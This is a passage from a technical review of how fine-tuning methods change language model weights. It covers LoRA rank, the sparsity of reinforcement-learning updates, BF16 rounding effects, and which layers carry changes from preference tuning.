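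If an adapter has three spare directions and the old task has a stable rank of 118.5, the error on the old task is at most about 2.5% of $C$. With a stable rank of 15.5 the limit is 19%, and with 1.2 it is higher than $C$, so it guarantees nothing. These three stable ranks come from the paper's simulations. An adapter can also be too small for the new task. Its error there is at least $C\,(1-r/\operatorname{sr}(\Theta_{\text{ft}}))$, so a rank-1 adapter for a task of stable rank 10 leaves at least 90% of the error. LoRA should therefore do best when the new skill is simple and the old one is spread over many directions.

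The theory fits the experiments on reasoning models, including the good results at rank 1. But nobody measured the stable rank of reasoning, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue is plausibly high because reasoning is complex. They then tested language understanding, an existing skill that they expected to be simpler. They trained an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion weights to refuse harmful requests, and measured both its safety and its language understanding. LoRA lost its advantage and no longer gave a good balance between the two.

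They count this as support for the theory, and it may be. But the model was also less than a quarter the size of their smallest reasoning model, and tiny updates work worse on small models, possibly for reasons unrelated to the stable rank of the old skill. Testing a large instruction-tuned model would have separated the two explanations. The exception deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because safety training is usually applied to ordinary instruction-tuned models.

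### When a higher rank makes training fail

Spare rank can do worse than erode an old skill. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained a Qwen3 base model with 8 billion weights by GRPO on the hardest problems in DeepMath, changing only the rank of the LoRA adapters:

| LoRA rank | Parameters trained | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
| 8 | 22 million | 78.1% |
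| 32 | 87 million | 77.3% |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |

A rank-128 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can, so the collapse can't be due to a lack of capacity. Training failed to find a solution that the adapter could represent. In the collapsed runs, the update was concentrated in a few directions and left most of the adapter's rank unused.

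Thinking Machines Lab had trained the same model on problems from the same collection without any such collapse. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the combined effect of batch size, number of updates and learning-rate schedule, and they don't claim a universal limit on rank. In their set-up, every method failed with a constant learning rate of the kind Thinking Machines Lab used. Rank 64 also collapsed in both of their runs with larger batches (128 or 256 answers instead of 64), although larger batches also meant fewer updates. A higher-rank adapter is therefore not necessarily a safer choice. Under the same procedure, the best LoRA result for the Llama 3.1 model was 2.7%, so the favourable result again came from Qwen.

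### What a small update implies about the frozen network

The thirteen-parameter result is fairly strong evidence that the frozen weights already held a method for solving word problems, and that the update made the model use it more reliably. TinyLoRA's random matrices exist before training and contain nothing about arithmetic. Everything the model learned from the rewards fits into 26 bytes, which is much too little to hold such a method. The steady fall of intrinsic dimension during pretraining also supports this conclusion.

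The thirteen trainable parameters act in every adapted matrix of every layer, so a small update can reorganise a good deal of computation rather than just switch on a finished reasoner or assistant. The alignment experiments also began late in training. Sun and colleagues started from a model that could already follow instructions, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman from models that could already sustain a long chain of reasoning. No experiment here turned a raw base model into a complete assistant by training only a few hundred parameters.

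A small update that is enough to produce a behaviour also doesn't show what full fine-tuning changes to produce the same behaviour. Xue and Mirzasoleiman subtracted the original weights of the 14-billion-parameter model from those of its fully fine-tuned version. In most layers, the difference had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. The best rank-1 approximation of a matrix captures a share of the sum of its squared entries equal to one divided by its stable rank, which here is only 1 to 2.5%. Full fine-tuning therefore reached much the same level of safety as a rank-1 adapter, but through an update that no rank-1 matrix closely approximates. Its training loss had no term that favoured a simple change, and gradients reached every weight.

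One small component of a large and complicated update might still account for its effect on refusals. The damage to reasoning suggests that the rest of the update also had an effect, but subtraction can't separate the useful part from the side effects. Full fine-tuning also doesn't always spread its changes over more directions than an adapter does. In Kazakov and Javat's reinforcement learning runs, its updates were concentrated in far fewer directions than those of some adapters with less than 0.6% as many trainable parameters, while the accuracies were similar. The size and shape of a full update have to be measured for each kind of training because they can't be inferred from the smallest adapter that works.

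## When every weight is free to move, how many do?

One would expect full fine-tuning to leave hardly any weight at exactly its old value. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that after preference tuning or reinforcement learning most weights do keep it. They took published models from before and after this stage and counted the weights that had stayed the same. If $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the lists of all $n$ weights before and after training, the update sparsity is

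$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1) = 1-\frac{\lVert\theta^1-\theta^0\rVert_0}{n}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. They treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than $10^{-5}$, to allow for limited precision. All the models stored their weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format with two to three decimal digits of precision.

By this count, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights did not change. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and 95.2% in the version with 70 billion. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% were unchanged despite thousands of training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged.

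Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, except for the small normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The updates were also nearly full rank, averaging 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum. In rank, they resembled the diagonal update in the first section rather than a merged LoRA update.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't explain this. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran GRPO, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The source of the training answers made a large difference. Supervised training on correct answers that the model itself had written left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7%. Updates therefore tend to be sparse when the model trains on text to which it already assigns high probability, whether the method is imitation or reinforcement.

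### Retraining only the weights that changed

To test whether the unchanged weights mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps of a solution. Each repeat used the same starting point and data as the first run, but at each step they set the gradient to zero for every weight that had stayed the same in that run.

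The restricted runs did at least as well as the full ones. With DPO, the restricted run averaged 41.9 on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3 for the full run. With PRIME, the restricted run solved 72.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.8% for the full run. The two versions of each model also had nearly the same weights, with 94.0% identical for DPO, 90.5% identical for PRIME, and all within $10^{-4}$ of each other.

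Those percentages are high partly because every weight outside the subnetwork matches automatically, having stayed the same in the first run and been frozen in the second. In the published DPO and PRIME models, 81.4% and 77.0% of the weights were unchanged. If a similar share stayed unchanged in the retrained models, the two versions agreed on roughly two thirds of the weights that changed under DPO and three fifths under PRIME. The subnetwork was also chosen using a finished run, so the experiment shows that training didn't need to change the other weights, but not that the subnetwork could have been identified beforehand.

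Mukherjee and colleagues also compared the subnetworks from runs that differed only in random seed. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. They took this as a sign that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork. They also estimated that about 72% of the weights in the PRIME run were never updated, but they inferred this from saved BF16 copies of the model, which can't record very small changes.

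### Steps too small to store

BF16 keeps eight significant bits, which gives 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps are wider for larger numbers. A weight near 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are about 0.000122 apart.

Suppose a weight's stored value is 0.0200195. The next value that can be stored is 0.0201416, and any increase smaller than half the gap, about 0.000061, is rounded away. A typical training step in reinforcement learning moves a weight by about 0.000003. After twenty such steps in the same direction, the weight has moved by 0.000060 and its stored value hasn't changed. The twenty-first step takes it past the halfway point, and the stored value jumps by 0.000122, about twice as far as the weight has moved.

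The steps can add up only if the training software keeps a record of them. It usually keeps a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, called the master weights, applies each step to this copy, and makes a rounded BF16 version for the network to compute with. If there is only a BF16 copy, each small step is immediately lost to rounding. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) describes discarding a first round of fine-tuning runs with this flaw, in which 77 to 98% of the weights never changed.

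Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights changed at each training step. They used GRPO to train five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems. About 99% of the weights kept the same BF16 value after a step, even though about 99% of the gradients were nonzero.

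Part of the reason is Adam, the optimizer that most developers use to turn gradients into steps. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. A weight with small gradients can therefore move as far as one with large gradients, and the learning rate sets the typical distance. A BF16 value changes only if the step is larger than roughly $|w|/256$, where $w$ is the weight. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical step is too small to change any weight larger than about 0.0008, and most weights are larger than that. Miahi and Belilovsky predicted from the sizes of the weights alone that rounding would hide 95 to 98% of the changes in a single step.

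This also helps explain the contrast with supervised fine-tuning, which usually uses a higher learning rate. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, reinforcement learning became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so developers can't simply raise the rate to make more weights move.

In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights by GRPO. They had to send updated weights between computers, so they measured how many changed in both the 32-bit master copy and the BF16 copy. In an average step, only 0.54% of the master weights stayed the same, compared with about 99.4% of the BF16 weights. When they rounded the weights from the same training to different formats, the share that changed depended on the format: 2.4% in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer gaps than BF16), 0.6% in BF16 and 0.07% in the coarse 8-bit format FP8.

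### One step and a whole run

The 99% figures describe a single step and Mukherjee and colleagues' figures describe whole runs, so they are compatible, but one can't be derived from the other. If each step changed a fresh random 1% of the weights, only about 2% would still be untouched after 400 steps. Whole runs leave far more unchanged, so the steps must keep changing many of the same weights. In *SparseRL-Sync*, by the tenth step, about three quarters of the weights that changed in a typical matrix had changed in an earlier step.

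Rounding probably makes some weights change repeatedly. Representable values are close together near a small weight, so its stored value changes easily, step after step, while a large weight may need dozens of steps in the same direction to change. A weight close to the halfway point between two representable values can also round up and then back down.

### The same training in 32 bits

If rounding causes the sparsity, training and storing the weights in 32 bits should remove it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* while investigating why reinforcement learning damages a model's earlier skills less than supervised training does. The sparse updates that Mukherjee and colleagues reported were a possible reason. But when Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32 bits, the models performed identically and the updates showed no sparsity. The updates had full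 rank for every training method.

They mention this result briefly and give no figures, but Altaf does. After his first round failed, he kept the weights in 32 bits, and at most 0.001% of them were unchanged after any run. His runs included DPO, so the finding also holds for preference tuning, at least in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights.

The number of changed weights therefore doesn't explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues found a better predictor: the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved on the new task. In a small image-recognition network, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58%. In language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

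They traced the difference to who writes the training answers. A model that samples its own answers only shifts probability among answers it might already have produced, so it usually finds a solution close to where it began. Supervised training can pull it towards text it would almost never have produced. Reinforcement learning without any penalty for wrong answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO, while an offline method that did use wrong answers, written by another model, caused about as much as supervised training. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding about whose answers lead to sparse updates. Training on a model's own answers seems to produce small changes, many of which are lost to rounding in BF16.

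### A better count

A separate problem is that BF16 values smaller than about 0.002 are spaced more closely than a fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$, so a stored weight can change without being counted. A weight can even double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and instead uses a tolerance that scales with the weight, which detects every change in a stored value.

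Zhu and colleagues counted 36 to 92% of weights as unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 19% after supervised training. Such counts depend heavily on the tolerance. For DeepScaleR, a published mathematics model, *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 77.4% using the fixed tolerance, while Zhu and colleagues found 53.8%. For DeepCoder, a published programming model, the figures were 70.3% and 45.5%. Mukherjee and colleagues' appendix shows the same sensitivity. With a much stricter tolerance of $10^{-8}$, their highest figure falls from 96.0% to 71.8%, and the figure for a model trained with PPO falls from 80.8% to 52.5%.

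| What the researchers compared | Source | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| One step of reinforcement learning, BF16 copy | Miahi and Belilovsky | about 99% |
| One step of reinforcement learning, 32-bit copy | Hu and colleagues, *SparseRL-Sync* | 0.54% |
| Whole run, preference tuning or reinforcement learning, BF16, fixed tolerance | Mukherjee and colleagues | 68.5–96% |
| Whole run, reinforcement learning, BF16, every stored change counted | Zhu and colleagues | 36–92% |
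| Whole run, supervised training, BF16, every stored change counted | Zhu and colleagues | 0.6–19% |
| Whole run, supervised training or DPO, 32-bit | Altaf | at most 0.001% |

The gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training remains under the better count. The sparsity is also real in one practical sense. A model that runs in BF16 uses only the stored values, so if 70% of them are unchanged, the other 30% account for the entire difference in its behaviour. But that does not mean training singled out those 30% and left the rest alone.

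### Three gates

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They argue that the pretrained model steers reinforcement learning towards particular weights and that BF16 merely makes this visible. Their account has three stages, which they call gates.

The first gate limits the size of each step. The drift penalty or PPO-style clipping keeps the model's output probabilities close to their old values. If the KL divergence in one step is at most $K$, then for a small step the change in a weight matrix satisfies approximately

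$$\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where the left side is the change's Frobenius norm, its overall size, and $\mu$ is the least sensitivity of the output to movement in any direction the update uses. Halving the permitted size of the change means cutting $K$ to a quarter. The limit is only informative if $\mu$ is not tiny. Large networks have many directions that barely affect the output, and for movement along those the formula permits very large steps.

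The second gate determines where the step goes. Zhu and colleagues call the strongest channels in a matrix's singular value decomposition its principal directions. They argue that the output is especially sensitive to changes in these directions, so a step with a limited effect on the output will mostly avoid them. The third gate, rounding, hides the small changes that remain elsewhere.

They support the second gate with several comparisons. Reinforcement learning turned the principal directions very little and left their strengths almost the same, while supervised training altered both much more. The weights that reinforcement learning changed overlapped with the principal weights less than chance would predict. The principal weights are the entries that are largest when the matrix is rebuilt from its strongest channels alone. Models tuned with DPO and a related preference method showed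 the same pattern, so it isn't confined to mathematics.

They then disturbed the geometry directly. In one layer of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, they rotated the attention value matrix and rotated the output matrix to compensate, so the network still computed exactly the same thing. After reinforcement learning, the weights that changed in that layer overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than chance would predict, while the overlap remained high in the layers they hadn't rotated.

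The rotation shows that the positions of the changed weights depend on how the pretrained matrix is written down, but it doesn't separate the effects of the second and third gates. Rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are large and which are small. An entry's size determines whether BF16 can register a small step, so rounding alone would move the visible changes. The same objection applies to the overlap with principal weights, which tend to be large. Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights were small more often than chance would predict. Repeating both tests with 32-bit weights would show how much of the pattern is due to rounding.

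### Do updates avoid the strongest directions?

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights while freezing different parts of its matrices. When they trained only the small or non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, the model followed nearly the same course as in full training. Training only the principal half gave the worst result of any selection. Rounding may have contributed here too, since larger weights need more steps before their stored values change.

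They also tried PiSSA, a variant of LoRA whose adapters start from the strongest directions of each matrix. It did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. They took this as further evidence that reinforcement learning should avoid those directions.

In *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026), which shares an author with *The Path Not Taken*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain the collapse differently. They compared PiSSA with MiLoRA, whose adapters start from the weakest directions. If the strongest directions were the problem, MiLoRA should have trained well, but it collapsed too. They blame both the directions the two methods choose and the way they scale their starting matrices. They built an adapter that starts from the same strongest input directions as PiSSA but without that scaling. Its other matrix starts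 at zero, as in ordinary LoRA. This adapter trained stably and outperformed ordinary LoRA.

The claim that updates avoid the principal directions also describes an average over the run. *GCPO* (2026) tracks the updates step by step and reports bursts in which they overlap with the principal directions more than usual, often shortly before accuracy drops. When the researchers strengthened the overlap, accuracy fell, and it fell further as they increased the overlap. This supports the idea that large changes in these directions do harm, but the bursts show that training doesn't reliably avoid them.

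A stable spectrum (the list of a matrix's channel strengths) is weak evidence that a model's original computation survives fine-tuning. *GRRR* (2026) compares weight matrices across 42 stages of fine-tuning and likewise finds that the overall shape of the spectrum hardly changes. But when Altaf added random noise the size of a real update to a model's weights, the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60% to 5%, while the effective rank, a common measure of the spectrum, barely changed.

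There seems to be good evidence that updates from reinforcement learning are small and that where they visibly change the weights depends on the pretrained model. But two runs can change many of the same weights in different ways. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained by reinforcement learning from a common starting point and found their updates nearly orthogonal in every layer, meaning that the directions of change had almost nothing in common. The updates may share positions simply because those weights are the easiest to move.

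### Full rank with few strong directions

Mukherjee and colleagues described the subnetwork as sparse but full-rank, which suggests a change that reaches into every part of each matrix's computation. Ordinary rank is a poor guide here because, unlike stable rank, it counts negligible directions in full, and rounding can create extra ones. Take a rank-1 change to a matrix of four rows and four columns, measured in units of the gap between neighbouring BF16 values, and round each entry to the nearest whole number:

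$$\begin{pmatrix}1.30&1.04&0.78&0.52\\1.00&0.80&0.60&0.40\\0.80&0.64&0.48&0.32\\0.60&0.48&0.36&0.24\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

After rounding, six of the sixteen changes disappear and the rank rises from 1 to 4, the maximum, although the stable rank rises only from 1 to about 1.2. So a dense, low-rank change can look sparse and full-rank once it is stored.

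Shenfeld and colleagues found that real updates are also full-rank in 32 bits, so rounding can't be the only cause. Any noise in the training will add a little to every direction. Altaf therefore compared updates with random matrices of the same shape. He first counted the directions with at least 1% of the strength of the strongest one, which gave a DPO update 96.6% of the maximum rank and random noise 99.6%. Their stable ranks differed much more, at 5.3% of the maximum for the update and 43.6% for noise. The update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and the tail still held most of its total squared size.

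*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) describes the same structure, in which preference tuning forms a compact group of strong directions and leaves a weaker remainder too large to ignore. Training on the model's own answers appears to make the update more concentrated. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own answers and a stronger model corrects them token by token. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) reports a stable rank of 9.15 for one such update and 46.48 for supervised training in a matched comparison, although the ordinary rank was at its maximum. The supervised figure is within the range that Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured for full safety tuning.

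A low stable rank does not show that a model has learned something specific. Altaf also ran DPO with half of the preference labels swapped at random, which left nothing consistent to learn, and the stable rank was almost the same as with the real labels (5.5% of the maximum). Training on text with its words in scrambled order produced the most concentrated update of all. He had to compare the directions of the updates to distinguish real preferences from swapped ones.

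### How much of an update one can discard

Researchers can also test how much of an update matters by compressing it and checking whether the model still works. Some compression is lossless. Miahi and Belilovsky send only the BF16 values that have changed since the last step, and the receiving computer can rebuild the new model exactly. For a model with 7 billion weights, this reduces each transfer from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes. *SparseRL-Sync* achieves similar savings, up to about a hundredfold, on models with as many as 671 billion weights. Both methods leave out only what rounding has already removed, so they don't show which changes are important.

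Lossy compression is more informative. DARE, an earlier technique for combining fine-tuned models, discards a random selection of the weight changes and scales up the rest. If it drops nine changes in ten, it multiplies the remaining ones by ten, so the average change stays the same. Each output of a matrix is a sum over many weights, so the random errors partly cancel. If an update still works after this, it can't depend much on exactly which weights carry it. But Wu and colleagues found that DARE and other standard merging methods worked for pairs of supervised models and made pairs of models trained by reinforcement learning worse. That may be because the updates of two such models point in unrelated directions, in which case the problem is more with combining updates than with compressing one.

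*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's update. Once scaled up, this single direction produced most of the gain in reasoning, although it made up only a minor part of the original update's squared size. At its original strength, it was too weak to have much effect.

*Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in its main Qwen example, the strongest direction typically held about 18% of an update's squared size. When scaled up by a factor of about 2.4 to match the size of the complete update, this direction scored 81.0 on one benchmark and 59.7 on another, compared with 76.7 and 55.9 for the complete update. Amplifying the complete update by matching factors raised the first score only to 77.6, so the improvement did not come from extra strength alone.

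So one direction per matrix can be enough to produce the gain, as rank-1 adapters had already suggested. But the amplified direction was weaker in the original update, where the other directions may also have contributed to the result. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* proposes that the weaker directions support safety and robustness. If that is right, compressing the update could preserve the model's mathematics score while losing part of its alignment.

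### Choosing the subnetwork before training

Mukherjee and colleagues identified their subnetwork only after training it. Two of them later tested whether one can identify a useful set of weights in advance. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, give each weight $\theta_i$ a score called its Fisher information:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\partial_i\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)^2\Big]$$

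The average is over prompts $x$ and answers $y$ that the model itself writes. The score is high if a small change in the weight strongly affects the probability of those answers. It doesn't depend on any reward. Yet it limits what a reward can do, because the average gradient for a weight satisfies

$$|g_i|\le s\,\sqrt{F_i}$$

where $s$ measures how much the rewards vary between answers. If a weight hardly affects the answers, no reward for those answers can give it a large gradient.

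Their explanation for low scores is that many weights affect all the likely next words alike. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that promotes words for drinks raises the logits of "tea" and "coffee" equally. Their relative probabilities stay the same, so the weight has little effect on what the model writes.

Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion weights on mathematics, allowing only the weights with the highest initial scores to change. Training 0.1% of the weights achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% achieved 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse. This shows that a useful small subnetwork exists and that one can find it before training starts, though Zhang and colleagues caution that it may not be the only one. The result concerns mathematics, and alignment training may need different weights.

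Their bound applies to gradients, but Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size when it sets the steps. That may be why weights with low scores still move in ordinary training. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps are proportional to the gradients. In reinforcement learning on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, a standard variant of Adam changed about 10% of the weights and SGD changed about 0.01%, or some 800,000. The models trained with SGD still performed competitively, so the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

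## Which layers carry the change?

Mukherjee and colleagues found similar proportions of changed weights in almost every layer, so counting changed weights gives little idea of which layers matter. Researchers have looked for the important layers by training some layers while freezing the rest, or by copying activations from a tuned model into its base model. They have variously found them at the bottom, middle and top of the network. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things.

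### Top layers against bottom layers

Sparrow learned its rules in the top fifth of its layers. For preference learning in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, that would have been a poor choice, according to Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*. They started from a model that had learned to imitate example conversations. They then ran DPO while letting only the first or last few of its 32 layers change. On two benchmarks, a language model compared the results with a reference model's answers:

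| Layers trained by DPO | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Last layer | 8.2% | 4.0% |
| Last three layers | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| First layer | 24.8% | 14.9% |
| First three layers | 25.3% | 16.4% |
| All layers | 26.2% | 20.2% |

Training the first layer alone gave 94% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on Arena-Hard and 69% on AlpacaEval 2. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), by three of the same researchers, reports the same figures and adds results for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. That model scored 9.8% on Arena-Hard with only the first layer trained, 4.0% with only the last layer trained, and 11.6% with full fine-tuning.

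The comparison may be unfair to the top layers. All the partial runs used the same learning rate, which was ten times the rate that had worked best for full fine-tuning of the larger model. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of ten, training the last layer gave 5.67, below the starting model's score in either turn (6.99 and 6.43). The training therefore made the model worse on this test, and a lower rate might have helped. Neither paper tried training the middle layers.

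### A new layer at the bottom

The same researchers used this result to design an adapter. They copy the network's first layer, set the last matrix in each of the copy's attention and MLP parts to zero, and insert the copy in front of the original. At first, the new layer adds nothing to the residual stream, so the network behaves exactly as before. DPO trains only this layer. In a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, it has about 3% as many weights as the whole model.

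| Model | New layer only, Arena-Hard | Full fine-tuning, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 24.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 45.1% | 45.5% |

The finished network can also process a prompt along two paths, one through the new layer and one around it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang mix the final scores for the next token:

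$$\text{scores}=\lambda\,\text{scores}_{\text{aligned}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{scores}_{\text{original}}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the aligned one. Both models use the same frozen layers after the new layer, so the aligned answers come from those frozen layers receiving a different input.

Editing only the bottom layer lowered the larger Qwen model's score in the second turn of MT-Bench from 7.01 to 6.70. The researchers attribute this to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. But full fine-tuning on the same data raised the score to 7.80, so the data can't be the whole explanation. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K also fell from 82.2% to 72.7%, while the larger Llama model's rose from 57.0% to 60.7%. Without GSM8K results for full fine-tuning, it's unclear whether Qwen's drop came from DPO itself or from restricting it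 to one layer.

### Training one block at a time

Zhang and Dong (2025) originally argued in *Hierarchical Alignment* that the lower layers handle grammar and the upper layers handle facts and logic. They reported that preference tuning of the top third of the layers worked best for facts and logic, by small margins. The findings changed in their 2026 revision, which excludes older training runs from its main results because an audit found a fault in how those runs split text into tokens.

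In the new experiments, Zhang and Dong used DPO on 10,000 preference pairs to train rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices of a contiguous block of about a third of the layers. They varied the block's position in the network, training with three random seeds at each position, and compared the DPO loss on held-out pairs. Training adapters in every layer reduced this loss from 0.693 to 0.674 for Qwen2.5 and to 0.655 for Llama 3.1. The table shows each block's share of this reduction, with layers numbered from 0.

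| Block with adapters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion, 28 layers | Llama 3.1, 8 billion, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 7% | 60% |
| Best block | 94% (layers 13–21) | 97% (layers 6–16) |
| Last third | 41% | 30% |

A block in or near the middle was best in both models. The bottom block did better than the top block in Llama but worse in Qwen. *Flexible Realignment* compared the two ends only in Llama models, so the advantage it reports for bottom layers may be specific to Llama. The new first layer did work in Qwen, but it was a complete layer with its own MLP and probably had more influence than thin attention adapters in the same region.

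A lower loss didn't reliably mean better answers. Zhang and Dong also tested a setup with as many trainable parameters as the middle block, but spread evenly over all layers. Its loss was higher in both models, yet two language models acting as judges preferred its Llama answers to the middle block's. The training was also rather weak, since even with adapters in every layer, both models ranked only about 59 to 60% of the held-out pairs correctly.

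To test which trained adapters a finished model depends on, Zhang and Dong took models with adapters in every layer and switched them off in all but one third of the network. The middle adapters alone preserved 76.5% of the loss reduction in Qwen and 64.5% in Llama, more than those at either end. But the quality of Llama's written answers depended more on the first third than on the middle. Switching off the first-third adapters lowered a judge's rating by 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, while switching off the middle third lowered it by only 0.03, which is within the noise.

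### Ranking individual matrices

Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, studied supervised fine-tuning at a finer scale. What they call a layer is a single weight matrix, and Llama 2 with 7 billion weights has 225 of them. They first train the model until its loss settles. Then they freeze everything and attach a score $s_i$ to the update of each matrix:

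$$W_i' = W_i+\sigma(s_i)\,\Delta W_i$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns each matrix's score into a number between 0 and 1 that scales the matrix's update. The method adjusts the scores to reduce the loss while limiting how many updates stay active. Matrices whose updates do the most to reduce the loss end up with the highest scores, and the top 75% count as important.

Across three datasets of example answers, the sets of important matrices had a Jaccard similarity (the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.89 to 0.93. Each set contains 75% of the matrices, so two random selections would already score about 0.60. Agreement on the unimportant matrices is more informative. A similarity of 0.90 implies that two datasets agree on about 84% of them, compared with 25% by chance. Between Llama 2 and Mistral, the similarity was 0.70, which implies agreement on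 about 47%. The ranking therefore seems to be stable for a given model and partly shared between these two families.

Freezing the least important quarter of the matrices slightly improved the results. Llama 2, fully fine-tuned on one dataset, scored 4.37 on MT-Bench with those matrices frozen and 4.18 with none frozen. But the paper gives two MT-Bench scores, 4.33 and 4.15, for what appears to be the same LoRA model, and that gap is about as large as the improvement from freezing. Training very few matrices provides better evidence. In Mistral, LoRA on the top 30% scored 4.75, compared with 4.68 for LoRA on all of them, and the top 10% still scored 4.39. About a third of the matrices are apparently enough, but they are scattered across the network's layers.

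### The weights that move most

Later studies of supervised fine-tuning compare the size of each layer's update with its usefulness. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) subtracted the base weights from the tuned weights in Mistral and in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The attention matrices changed most in the top layers, but LoRA worked best without adapters on those layers. Adapters on the middle 60% of the network reached 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for adapters on every layer. Training only the top or bottom fifth gave worse results.

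*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) describes the same mismatch across a large collection of tuned models. Changes were larger in higher layers, but their size correlated most closely with improved performance about 60% of the way up. This correlation doesn't show that the middle changes caused the improvement. The middle layers also aren't always the best ones to train. *DiaBlo* (2025) trained a Llama 3 model on GSM8K eight layers at a time. Accuracy was 60.7% for the bottom eight layers, then fell to 58.9%, 40.5% and 31.6% for each higher group.

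Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) measured the necessity and plasticity of each layer in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* Necessity is how much the loss rises when the network skips the layer, and plasticity is how large an update the layer receives in fine-tuning. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion weights, the layers' rankings by necessity and by plasticity were negatively correlated. The most necessary layers were near the bottom, and the largest updates were near the top. The correlation was negative with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the LoRA adapters weren't responsible for it. It was close to zero in a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 70 billion, where some large updates also appeared in early layers.

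Abbes and colleagues suggest that a late layer can influence the output directly without disturbing what earlier layers have computed, which makes it an easy place to store something new. But storing it there may increase forgetting. When they trained transformers on two tasks in succession, the models forgot more of the first task if only the layers with the largest updates were trained for both tasks than if only those with the smallest were.

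In single preference-tuning runs, Zhang and Dong found the largest adapter updates in the middle layers of both models, with a smaller late peak in Llama. The evidence in this section doesn't establish that preference tuning changes the top layers most.

### Swapping activations between two models

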